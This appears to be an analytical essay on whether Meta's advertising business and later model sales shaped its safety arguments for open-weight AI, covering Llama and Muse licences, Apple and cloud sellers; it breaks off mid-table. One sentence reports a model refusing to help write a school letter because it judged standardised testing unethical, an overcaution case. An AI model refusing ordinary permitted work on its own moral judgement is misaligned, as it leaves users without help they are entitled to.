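Meta's business may predict each safety argument in the essay, merely permit it or be irrelevant to it. The business predicts an argument if it makes Meta more likely than other supporters of open weights to use that argument. It permits an argument if Meta can make it without harming its sales, even if many others make it too. It is irrelevant to an argument if companies with opposite interests use that argument just as readily.

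Zuckerberg first discussed unintended harm, such as bad health advice or a future model that pursues its goals at humanity's expense. He argued that open models should be safer in this respect because many people can examine them, which he said has historically made open-source software more secure. The comparison with software is imperfect because outsiders can read a program's code and often see which line is wrong, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that even its developer can't fully interpret. Scrutiny also helps only if users want the faults repaired. Patel pointed out that people could remove an open model's safeguards by training it further, and Zuckerberg agreed that some would try.

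The scrutiny argument is compatible with Meta's business, but university researchers who sell nothing also make it, so Meta's use of it tells us little about the company's motives. Meta also stood to benefit from scrutiny, since it said in 2023 that its own teams would learn from how others used Llama. But any developer that publishes weights gets this benefit, whatever it sells.

On deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg proposed to start by asking whether a model helps people do more harm than they could with what they quickly find through a search engine, since developers train models largely on information from the internet. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed using a search engine, and 11 would succeed using a model. The model would then add one successful attack, not 11. But a model can do things that a search engine can't, which weakens the comparison. Patel gave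 the example of a model that looks at a photograph of a failed smallpox culture and explains what to change. Zuckerberg accepted in his essay that models might one day help individuals create new harms, so his argument could justify releasing Llama 3.1 without justifying the release of its successors.

Advertising is irrelevant to this argument, because every developer benefits from a standard that ignores harm people could have done anyway. OpenAI, which sold access to closed models, used much the same baseline in a January 2024 experiment. It compared participants who planned a biological attack using GPT-4 and the internet with participants who used only the internet. This comparison leaves out the extra control a developer has over a model it hosts.

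Zuckerberg relied on a balance of power to address the point when individuals could do serious new harm with AI. If everyone had similar models, he argued, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep small bad actors in check. He based this argument on Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch people using weaker ones. In the Patel interview, he described foreign election interference as an arms race that Meta was winning, and argued that a hacker with a weak AI would have less success against a system guarded by a strong one. When Patel asked about biological weapons, where attack might be much easier than defence, Zuckerberg replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that."

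Meta's business helps to predict this argument, though partly because of what its executives have experienced rather than how the company makes money. Executives who have spent years removing harmful posts will naturally think of safety as a contest between large defenders and small attackers. A drug company might think first of mistakes that can't be undone. We would therefore expect Meta to make this comparison even if it gained nothing from open weights. The comparison could also support the opposite policy, because small attackers would be even weaker if only governments and large companies had powerful models.

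Meta's safety argument favours openness only if we also distrust the few organisations that would control closed models. Zuckerberg did distrust them, and told Patel that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI. He worried most about an untrustworthy government or company having much stronger AI than everyone else. Of his safety claims, this is the one we would most expect from Meta's business, because the danger he saw for society, a few organisations controlling the best AI, closely resembled the danger he saw for Meta. Many people with no stake in Meta also fear concentrated power, so the resemblance doesn't show that he was insincere. But it does suggest why Meta's doctrine gave so much weight to this fear rather than to the fear of misuse.

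Zuckerberg's last argument concerned powerful states, mainly China. He wrote that closing American models wouldn't keep them from a state good at espionage, because a stolen model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent the theft. If all models were closed, he argued, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have them, while universities and small businesses went without. But poor security could equally be a reason to improve it. And even if China could steal any model, most criminals couldn't, so the argument does little to justify giving the weights to everyone.

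Meta's business also permits the espionage argument, which some competitors would find awkward to make. A company that charges for a secret model won't want to tell customers and investors that spies can easily steal it. Meta's income didn't depend on keeping Llama secret, so it could admit that the industry's security was weak. We might therefore hear the argument more often from companies that publish weights, even if executives at every company privately believed it.

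### Whom the licence left out

Meta limited Llama 2's openness for the largest companies. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allowed people to use, copy and modify the model for free. But a company needed a separate licence if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release, and Meta could refuse that licence "in its sole discretion". A start-up that grew past 700 million users later would keep its rights.

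*Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) named Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as services that the threshold seemed to exclude. All three compete with Meta for people's attention. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Robison the clause looked like a way to stop large competitors from benefiting from Meta's work, and Meta declined to comment. Zuckerberg gave another reason in a second interview with Patel, in April 2025. He said cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google should at least talk to Meta before selling its model, and he asked the same of Apple. He said Meta generally wasn't trying to stop anyone from using Llama.

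Both explanations fit part of the clause. Zuckerberg had said a year earlier that Meta had deals with essentially all the major cloud companies, so for them the clause was in effect an invitation to negotiate a price. But if reselling had been Meta's only concern, it could have written a clause about that. Instead it based the clause on user numbers, which also covered social networks that had no plans to resell the model. Under either explanation, the motive was commercial. The clause did nothing to prevent misuse, and it was hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's later argument that large institutions would use open models to keep small bad actors in check, since it required the largest companies to ask permission first.

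The clause doesn't fit the complement mechanism perfectly. A company that only wanted AI to be cheap wouldn't charge hosts a share of their revenue, because the hosts would probably pass some of that cost on to customers. Meta seems to have wanted both widespread use and a payment from the biggest resellers.

Another term barred people from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. This, too, protected Meta's investment more than it protected the public. Meta later relaxed the term, and by April 2025, according to Patel, people could train other models with Llama if the new models' names began with "Llama". The change suited a company trying to make its model an industry standard. However, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* still included the 700-million limit.

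Meta put its safety restrictions in a separate policy, which banned uses such as weapons development, malware and the operation of critical infrastructure. The policy gives Meta grounds to withdraw a licence or sue, but Meta can act only if it learns of the misuse. The commercial terms were easier to enforce than the safety terms, because it is harder for a company with 700 million users to hide a product built on Llama than it is for a criminal working alone.

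### Was Llama open at all?

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, objected to Meta's use of the term "open source". *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed the wider access to AI but said that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The organisation's definition forbids discrimination against groups of people or fields of work, and the Llama licence discriminated against both. *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* added that newer versions excluded people in the European Union, and accused Meta of "open washing".

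In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) summarised it, developers must provide the code, the parameters and information about the training data. Meta disagreed with the definition, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) said that "there is no single open source AI definition" because earlier ones didn't cover the complexity of modern models. The reply has some merit, since a model can be open in some respects and closed in others. But it doesn't answer the complaint about Meta's licence, which restricted users in ways unrelated to technical complexity.

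Meta's vocabulary wasn't consistent either. Euronews reported in April 2025, in an article the Open Source Initiative reproduced, that Meta had called Llama 4 "open weight" after such criticism. That month, Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had "basically pioneered the open-source LLM [large language model] thing".

The dispute matters for safety because Zuckerberg's first argument depends on what outsiders can examine. With the weights, they can test a model's behaviour, study its inner workings and retrain it. Without the training data, they can't easily tell whether a model learned something dangerous, or whether it did well on a test because it had already seen the answers. Meta had a legal reason to keep the data private, because writers suing it over Llama alleged that it had downloaded pirated books. That reason is unrelated to advertising, so a company's openness can depend on interests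 other than its main source of income.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, November 2024). They accepted that open models can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend them. But building and running large models also takes data, labour, software and enormous computing power, much of which a few companies control. The researchers concluded that openness alone doesn't disturb this concentration, and that talk of openness often helps to increase it. They also observed that some powerful companies were trying to influence policy by calling open AI good for innovation and democracy, while others were doing so by calling it unsafe.

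If they are right, Meta could publish weights without giving up much power, and might even gain some as outsiders built on its technology. Zuckerberg wanted Llama to become a standard for this reason. Meta's reply to the Open Source Initiative came a month before the article and concerned only the definition, but Zuckerberg's essay contains a partial answer to the charge about power. Developers who hold a model's weights depend less on its maker, even if they rent the computers it runs on. Llama could therefore weaken the sellers of closed models without weakening the owners of data centres, including Meta. That would suit Meta's interests well but fall well short of the wide distribution of power that Zuckerberg promised in his safety case.

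### Apple as a test

Like Meta, Apple doesn't rely on selling access to AI models as its main source of income. If that were enough to make a company favour openness, Apple would publish its best models and argue that doing so is safe.

In April 2024 Apple published OpenELM, a set of small language models. MacRumors' *Apple Releases Open Source AI Models That Run On-Device* (2024) reported that they came with training logs, intermediate versions and instructions for training on public datasets, and VentureBeat noted that the licence didn't prohibit commercial use. In these respects Apple was more open than Meta. Apple also said that sharing models would help researchers investigate risks and biases, a modest form of Zuckerberg's scrutiny argument. But OpenELM was a research project, and Apple didn't extend the policy to the models in its products.

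In 2025, Apple's AI researchers wanted to publish several of those models, but the software chief, Craig Federighi, refused, according to a report by The Information quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple almost open-sourced its AI models, here's why it didn't*. Federighi reportedly wrote that other companies' open models already gave researchers enough to work with, and worried that the public would think Apple had compromised too much to make its models run on iPhones. Nothing in the report suggests he thought publication was dangerous. That year, Apple let app developers use a small model on people's devices but kept its stronger server model for itself, The Decoder reported.

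Apple's policy hardly changed in 2026. It built five new models with Google's help and stated that they run only on its customers' devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing data on servers without storing it. MacRumors (2026) reported that smaller developers could use the server models for free, so Apple wasn't protecting income from model access. Apple promised to publish the code of the framework that connects apps to its models, but that code doesn't include the models' weights. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, found that one of the models is stored on users' Macs but that Apple's licence bars them from reverse engineering it.

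Apple's published principles for responsible AI cover useful tools, fair representation, careful design and privacy, but include no position on whether open weights make the world safer. Privacy is an easy principle for a company that sells expensive devices and can promise to process data on them, so it suits Apple's business about as well as openness suited Meta's.

The comparison with Apple counts against the claim that Meta favoured open models simply because it didn't sell access to them. Apple's wish to keep its devices distinctive could explain why the two companies differed, but Apple also had a reason to publish models, since free models that run well on Macs make them more attractive to buyers. Apple can get this benefit from other companies' models, as it did in October 2026, when it helped Meta bring an open-weight model to Macs, according to *Meta and Apple team up to bring powerful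 open-weight AI to Macs* (Hardy, 2026). Its interests were therefore compatible with either publishing its own models or keeping them closed.

Apple isn't an advertising company on Meta's scale, so comparing the two can't show whether advertising itself leads to openness. Snap is a closer comparison because it earned most of its revenue from advertising, but Robison reported that its chatbot used OpenAI's technology, so Snap had no comparable model to publish. Advertising income could favour openness only at a company that had already decided to build its own models. Meta and Apple both made that decision, but Apple controls the phones on which Meta's apps run, and Zuckerberg's strongest commercial reason for openness was his wish never to depend on such a company again. Neither company sells models, so the threat of dependence better explains their difference, although Apple's weaker models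 and long habit of secrecy could also explain why it published so little.

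## What happened to Meta's doctrine when its business began to change?

Zuckerberg told Patel in April 2024 that Meta would have less reason to publish a model once the model itself became a product. Meta has since tried to turn its models into products. It built a new AI lab, began charging developers for access and launched a personal agent that it hopes people will pay for. Because Zuckerberg ran the company throughout, and advertising still supplied almost all of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, we can compare what Meta said and published before and after it had models to sell. But Meta also put a new executive in charge of its AI work, Chinese developers overtook it in open-weight models, and models in general became much more capable. Any of these changes could have altered its doctrine even without the new revenue.

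### From July 2025 to October 2026

Zuckerberg voiced caution about open release before Meta had anything new to sell. In July 2025, soon after Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* described it as a first step in scaling up the lab's models. Meta kept the weights private, but Zuckerberg promised new open source models in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In May, Wang said that safety checks had made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release.

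Meta opened a paid API on July 9. Hutchinson (2026) linked it to the company's search for income from AI in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the API as Meta's first paid access to its models and as a move from open alternative to low-cost competitor. By August, Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) reported, Meta was charging $1.25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $4.25 per million it produced. Customers on a "contributor" tier paid $0.10 and $0.20. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* explains that they got the same model and, in return, let Meta train on what they sent and received.

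The table lists changes in Meta's business alongside its leaders' statements on safety and openness. Release dates for the Muse Spark models and the smaller Muse Glimmer come from Mixpeek's *Muse Spark*. The launch of the Muse agent comes from Insider Monkey's *Meta’s (META) Muse Launch Turns the AI Debate toward Subscription Economics*. Information on Muse Wonder comes from Faridi (2026), *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, and Kitson (2026), *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

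| Date | Business | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Meta has just set up a new AI lab | Zuckerberg says Meta must be careful about which models it publishes |
| April 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model | Zuckerberg says the Muse family will include open source models |
| May 2026 | Meta cuts about 8,000 jobs | Wang says safety checks made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release |
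| July 2026 | Meta opens its paid API; Zuckerberg tells investors it may also sell computing power | Zuckerberg says Meta is "not dogmatic" about open source and plans a mix of open and closed models |
| August 2026 | Meta launches a coding agent, Muse Code, and publishes the weights of Muse Glimmer | Zuckerberg publishes *The Future is for Everyone* |
| September 2026 | Meta launches its personal agent, Muse, and Muse Spark 1.3 | The August doctrine stands |
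| October 12, 2026 | Meta launches Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model meant to bring in subscriptions | Wang cites security and performance when Meta keeps its strongest model closed |
| October 15, 2026 | Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open, with a separate agreement for large hosting companies | Meta says open weights spread the benefits of AI and help safety research |

The order of events fits poorly with the business-model thesis. Zuckerberg gave his warning eight months before Meta withheld Muse Spark, and Meta withheld the model three months before it opened the paid API. If Meta had published models only to make a complement cheap, it should have kept publishing its best one until it had sales to protect.

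A defender of the thesis could reply that a company's plans for sales matter as well as its current sales. Meta had forecast large AI revenues as early as June 2024, and a company that expects to sell a model within months has a reason not to give it away. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because outsiders usually learn about a company's plans only after it has acted on them.

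### What Meta planned to sell

On Meta's July 2026 call, Zuckerberg described "a large enterprise opportunity" that included APIs, agents that talk to a business's customers, and possibly computing power. He said companies were offering to rent Meta's computing power for much more than it had cost. He expected a significantly higher margin from selling "intelligence", meaning access to models, than from renting out computing power.

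This was a considerable change from spring 2025, when he said Meta's chips were worth more to its own apps than to outside developers. Meta then had few worthwhile sales to lose by publishing a model, but by July 2026 it expected to make some.

Two analysts asked how open models fitted with this. Zuckerberg answered that they didn't take away from the API business, because "someone still needs to run the models", and a company that ran them efficiently would have an advantage. His answer is hard to reconcile with what he had said earlier on the call about margins. Once many firms can host the same model, they compete on price, and each earns roughly what it would from renting out computing power. Meta could still make money by hosting an open model, but it would lose much of the extra margin it hoped to earn from the model itself.

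Zuckerberg also said in 2026 that customers around the world would want control over the models they used and wouldn't want to depend on a few closed labs. He had made the same argument about Meta's own dependence in 2024, and now he extended it to customers. A company that sells to businesses may need to offer an open model to win customers who want that control.

### Safety as a balance of power

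Zuckerberg set out the accompanying doctrine in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated August 10, 2026. The balance of power had been one of several safety arguments in his July 2024 essay. In the new essay, he called it the foundation of safety and applied it to jobs, crime, government tyranny and human control over AI.

He reasoned that because people hold different values, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', and nobody could make it benevolent to everyone. He therefore rejected what he called the conventional view, that developers can make AI safe by taking enough time to align one system. He argued that safety would instead come from many people and organisations having superintelligent agents that check each other. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even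 with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today.

The example works because two equally good lawyers largely cancel each other out in front of a judge, but attack and defence don't always do so. A defender's agent can repair software within minutes, whereas a vaccine takes months to make and distribute, however quickly someone designs it. Zuckerberg treated biological weapons separately for something like this reason. He wanted governments to control the physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments, and labs to keep reducing the risk in their models. But he also noted that such attacks had rarely been a significant problem, and proposed that Meta and others adjust their strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. That policy is sensible for harms that start small, but much less reassuring for a pandemic, because the first example could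 already be a disaster.

Under his proposal, defenders such as the police and the military would have more computing power than criminals and, in some cases, more advanced models. He suggested that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it could repair critical systems before the public got access. He preferred this to a fixed review period because he thought delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead.

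In the essay, Zuckerberg defined *alignment* as making sure that an agent shares the goals and values of the person using it, within legal and safety limits. Researchers often use the word instead for making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, or what is good for people in general. Zuckerberg accused most other labs of using alignment to enforce a central set of values, citing a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

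He then argued that people won't trust agents with sensitive tasks unless the agents serve their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, Meta "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This is one of the weakest steps in the essay. People adopt many products that don't serve their long-term interests, and ordinary use reveals frequent faults better than rare ones. If an agent behaved well for years and failed only in unusual circumstances, billions of people might adopt it before anyone noticed. The argument is also very convenient for a company whose main skill is getting billions of people to use its products, because it treats commercial success as proof of safety. Bénabou's account of motivated belief would lead us to expect such an inference, although a person with no stake in Meta could make the same mistake.

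Zuckerberg thought the worst danger was that leading labs would train powerful models and keep them for themselves. However much a lab justified this as responsible, he wrote, it would lead towards a single superintelligence that no other system could check. He meant models that the public can't use at all, which doesn't include a model that a company offers in an app while keeping its weights private. His 2024 essay had favored open models over closed ones, such as OpenAI's paid products. In 2026 he instead favored models that people can use over models that they can't, and Meta's own paid products were among those he favored.

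In the essay, Zuckerberg also imagined a self-improving AI that learned to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electric power. It would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to match everyone else combined. He answered that Meta, other labs and cloud companies should build enough capacity to let AI improve itself while still devoting the significant majority to people's own goals. On his figures, though, even 98% of the computing power would leave people outmatched unless their agents quickly received the same improvements.

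Finally, Zuckerberg defended distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He thought the United States couldn't lead in open source without it, and he wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Developers of leading models object that distillation lets competitors copy expensive work cheaply. It can also spread a model's abilities without its safeguards. Zuckerberg had a consistent answer to this safety objection, because he thought spreading abilities widely was safer than concentrating them.

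### Which parts suit Meta's products?

The definition of alignment suits Meta's planned products well. A personal agent that handles someone's health, money and relationships is worth paying for only if it works for that person. The definition fits the subscriptions Meta hopes to sell better than the advertising it earns money from now, because advertisers pay Meta to influence what people want. Zuckerberg had told investors on the July call that Meta would earn money when its agents achieved results for businesses, but in the essay he didn't discuss what an agent should do when the product that best serves its owner isn't the one a business has paid to promote.

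He also described part of Meta's pricing as a way to share the benefits of superintelligence. People who want more computing power than the free version provides would bid for it at auction, which he said would guarantee the lowest possible price and send capacity to its most valuable uses. On the call, he had compared this auction to the one Meta runs for advertisers. Similarly, his answer to self-improving AI requires enormous computing power, and Meta was already planning to spend $130–145 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

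Board approval is harder for the thesis to explain. Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. A company interested only in sales has little reason to let its board delay a product. But the change might constrain Zuckerberg little. He acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, and as its controlling shareholder he can replace directors who obstruct him. He also urged other labs to adopt similar structures, and some of their chief executives have less control over their boards than he does. The announcement would become strong evidence against the thesis if the board stopped a profitable release and its members kept their seats.

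Meta has promised a private mode. If Meta can't see what people tell their agents, it can't use those conversations to choose advertisements or train models. It also can't watch for misuse, which is one of the main safety advantages of hosting a model. But privacy may be necessary to persuade people to hand over their bank accounts and medical records. Meta seems to value both privacy and data, since it offers contributors a discount of more than 90% for permission to train on their work.

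Zuckerberg also opposed restrictions on foreign open models, many of which compete directly with Meta's. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have welcomed such restrictions, especially if it had just begun selling access to its models, as Meta had. But he did support export controls on advanced chips, which slow the same rivals. He may have feared that a rule against Chinese open models would become a precedent for restricting American ones, or he may have believed what he wrote about giving people a choice.

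His defence of distillation carries both a benefit and a risk for Meta. A developer that is behind can catch up by learning from the leaders' outputs, but once it sells access to its own models, competitors can learn from its outputs in the same way. Meta had previously put more weight on protecting its own work. The Llama 2 licence, for example, banned using the model's outputs to improve other models. The broad principle that developers may learn from anything they can observe would also help Meta in disputes over training data, such as the writers' lawsuit over Llama.

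### The licence for Muse Spark Open

Meta's licences show its commercial interests more clearly than its essays do. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports the terms of the Muse Model License, which Meta wrote for the October release. Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. A company that charges customers for access to a hosted copy needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

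The 700-million-user clause in the Llama licences instead applied to large social networks, whether or not they meant to resell the model. On Riley's account of the new terms, a rival social network could build Muse Spark Open into its app without paying, while a much smaller firm that sells access to the model would need Meta's permission. Meta's main commercial restriction used to protect its position in the market for people's attention and now protects its sales of model access. Meta rewrote the restriction within months of starting to sell that access. Among the changes in 2026, this one gives the business-model thesis some of its best support, although it concerns the terms of release rather than danger.

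The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has a similar clause in the licence for its model Kimi K3. According to IntuitionLabs, the licence requires an agreement from companies that sell hosted models once their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 consecutive months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Meta may just have followed an existing pattern. But both companies sell access to their own models, and a shared commercial interest is a likely reason they chose the same threshold for the same kind of customer.

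Wang's remark that small users may later scale up suggests another commercial purpose. A start-up can build a hosting business on Muse Spark Open without paying. By the time its revenue passes $20 million, switching to another model may be expensive, which would give Meta an advantage in negotiating terms. Software firms have long given products to small customers for this reason, so the free terms needn't be a sacrifice.

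The hosting clause keeps Meta a say over the large businesses through which most people are likely to use the model. Anyone may download the weights, but few people can run the model themselves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) praises the freedom to run advanced models at home, but running this one takes two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta listed seven hosting platforms that offered the model on the first day, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq.

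The release still gives a university, hospital or small company with enough hardware the usual benefits of open weights, including independence from Meta's prices. But through the licence, Meta found a way to keep charging some users of a model whose weights it had given away. The simplest form of the complement theory leaves out that possibility.

### Five explanations

Meta's search for new revenue explains its closed models fairly well. Meta designed Muse Wonder for its personal agent, and Faridi reported that the company was trying to earn subscription income outside advertising. Giving away the model behind a new subscription would help competitors offer the same thing for less. But the search for revenue doesn't by itself explain why Meta published Muse Spark Open three months after it started selling access to earlier versions of the same model.

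Wang said that safety checks had stopped Meta from publishing Muse Spark, and some of what followed supports him. Meta built Muse Spark Open from Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it additional safety training. Riley reported that this training was meant to help the model remain safe without the safeguards on Meta's own services. Meta also said that the model had met the thresholds in its safety framework. A limit on capability alone couldn't explain why Meta withheld the first version of Muse Spark and published a later one, but better safeguards could.

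However, Zuckerberg gave investors a different reason for the pause. He said on the July call that open models take more work, because a company can tolerate uneven abilities in a model built for its own products, whereas outsiders will use an open one for all sorts of things. He hadn't wanted this work to slow the new lab down. In the August essay he wrote that Meta would resume open releases now that the lab was running. His reason and Wang's can both be true, but Zuckerberg didn't mention danger as the reason for the pause on the call or in the essay. Meta also sets its own thresholds, and it published the weights before its full evaluation report was ready, though it released detailed results in a shorter document. Outsiders would find the safety explanation easier to accept if they could compare the withheld model's test results with the published model's.

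The weakness of Meta's models helps to explain the reopening. A developer loses little by publishing a model if customers can already download a better one. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that Muse Spark Open was by far the strongest American open model, but still behind the best Chinese ones. Without it and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than any Western one. Riley reported that in Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, against 85 for Kimi K3, though it beat every listed rival on a test of using software tools. Weakness explains the closing less well. Ars Technica noted that Meta's previous models had received a middling response, and a company in that position usually gains attention by publishing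 its work.

Investors had reasons to press Meta for income. In the second quarter of 2026, its expenses grew by 55%, its capital spending reached $31.1 billion and its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was only $784 million. On the earnings call, one analyst asked which of the new businesses would show material returns first. Another asked whether Meta needed to develop its own frontier model if good open ones were available. Zuckerberg replied that the open models weren't as strong and that relying on other companies' decisions was risky. This pressure favours closed models and paid access, but Meta still published Muse Spark Open in October, although the pressure hadn't eased.

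Investors may even have favoured Meta's return to open models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributes that return to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses' wish to control the models they use. On this reading, Meta published weights because its new customers wanted them, a commercial reason unrelated to advertising.

A further possible motive, though probably a weak one, is that the EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and developers must still publish a summary of training data. Meta had already published such a summary for its closed model Muse Spark, and AIAL's *Muse Spark* evaluated that summary. The European Commission's guidelines also rule out licences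 that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, as the Muse licence does for large hosts. Muse Glimmer has a better claim to the exemption because Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. But Meta hadn't previously made a special effort to be open in Europe. The Llama 4 terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, withheld rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU.

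### What the simple thesis misses

The simplest version of the business-model thesis is that a company that earns money from advertising publishes its models and calls openness safe, while a company that sells access to its models keeps them closed and calls openness dangerous. This predicts the closed Muse Spark if we count Meta's plans as part of its business, and it predicts the closed Muse Wonder either way. It doesn't predict Muse Spark Open, or that Zuckerberg would call restrictions on open source a mistake a month after Meta opened its paid API.

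Applying the thesis to each model separately would improve it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $500 million a year in profit from access to its newest model and $50 million from an older one. Publishing either model would bring in $100 million through outside improvements, new customers and hosting fees, but would eliminate 60% of that model's profit. The developer would lose $300 million by publishing the newest model, three times what it would gain. It would lose only $30 million by publishing the older one, for a net gain of $70 million. That gain would disappear if the free model drew away enough customers to reduce the newest model's profit by more than 14%.

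Meta's releases follow this pattern closely. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 in early August and replaced it with version 1.3 in September. It then launched Muse Wonder on October 12 and published a version of 1.2 three days later, when 1.2 was ten weeks old. Zuckerberg had written in August that competitors copy innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If he was right, Meta gave the model away at about the time its lead would have ended anyway.

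The thesis also needs to allow for a doctrine that outlasts the business it suited. Meta changed what it published within a year, but it kept the belief that wide distribution makes AI safer, which Zuckerberg had held since before Meta had any models to sell. He revised the doctrine mostly by broadening "distribution", which once meant mainly that people could download Llama and now also covers a paid API, a subscription and a free assistant in WhatsApp. This looks more like selection or sincere belief than calculation, since an executive who chose doctrines for profit might have dropped a commitment that still limits what Meta can say about its rivals' open models. But a broad doctrine does have commercial advantages, because it lets Meta decide model by model what to publish without having to announce a change in doctrine.

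With these additions the thesis fits the record, but the fit is weak evidence because we made them after seeing the record. They are worth keeping only if they make predictions that could prove wrong. The refined thesis implies that Meta will publish Muse Wonder's weights, if at all, only after it has something better to sell, and that its licences will continue to restrict hosting companies more than ordinary users. If Meta published its best model while people were still paying for it, the thesis would have failed to predict Meta's most expensive decision. A test of the doctrine itself is whether Zuckerberg would still defend everyone's right to train on the outputs of Meta's models if Meta took the lead. Meta gains from distillation while it is behind, but would lose money if others used it to copy Meta's models.

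## Do cloud sellers favour models that run on their own servers?

Microsoft and Amazon earn much of their AI income by running models on their servers, including models developed by other companies. If business models explain safety doctrines, the simplest prediction is that both will call hosted models safe and downloaded ones dangerous. Microsoft came close to that view in 2023, when it asked governments to license powerful models and the data centres that run them. Amazon made no comparable proposal, and by late 2026 both companies were selling access to open-weight models alongside closed ones.

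### How Microsoft and Amazon earn from AI

Azure and AWS rent out computing power, including the machines other companies use to train and run their models. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Azure's revenue grew by 48% and AWS's by 39%. Bishop (2026) noted in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Microsoft had never published a quarterly figure for Azure before.

OpenAI is an especially important customer for Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was about two-thirds above the quarterly average for the year to June 2026, when OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion. The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* cites a Bloomberg estimate that this was more than half of Microsoft's AI business. The $24.1 billion includes revenue-sharing payments, according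 to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026), so Microsoft earns from OpenAI's own sales as well as from its use of Azure.

Both companies also resell other developers' models. On Microsoft's fourth-quarter earnings call (2026), Nadella said that Foundry, the company's service for building with AI models, had 100,000 customers by July 2026 and that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. The number of tokens handled by Amazon's Bedrock grew nearly 17-fold in a year, and Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy told investors in October that inference, which means running trained models, made up well over half of AWS's AI revenue. He thought Bedrock could become as large as EC2, Amazon's main service for renting computers, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

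Microsoft and Amazon also sell their own models, MAI and Nova respectively. On its April 2026 call, Microsoft gave lower costs as one reason for developing its models. Nadella said that by July, a small MAI model was doing the most common tasks in Excel about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for much less money.

Finally, both companies profit when the developers they invest in become more valuable. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, according to 中财网's *微软Anthropic单季获利32亿 OpenAI全年赚50亿* (2026). It also invested $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments in the third quarter of 2025.

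Neither company publishes how its AI revenue divides between open and closed models. The closest figure comes from Microsoft, which said in April 2026 that 5,000 Foundry customers had used open-source models. According to Microsoft, Foundry had 80,000 customers in October 2025 and 100,000 by July 2026, so about one in 20 had used an open model. This share doesn't measure spending, and it leaves out customers who installed open models themselves on ordinary rented Azure machines.

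### Who earns when the weights are free?

An invented example shows why a cloud seller's interest is hard to predict. An insurance company uses AI to process claims and can run a model in four ways. Unless it runs the model on its own hardware, it also buys storage and databases from the cloud seller, and the seller makes $10 a month on them.

| How the insurer runs the model | Monthly price of model use | Developer receives | Cloud's running cost | Cloud's total profit, with storage and databases |
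|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through the cloud's service | $100 | $60 | $25 | $25 |
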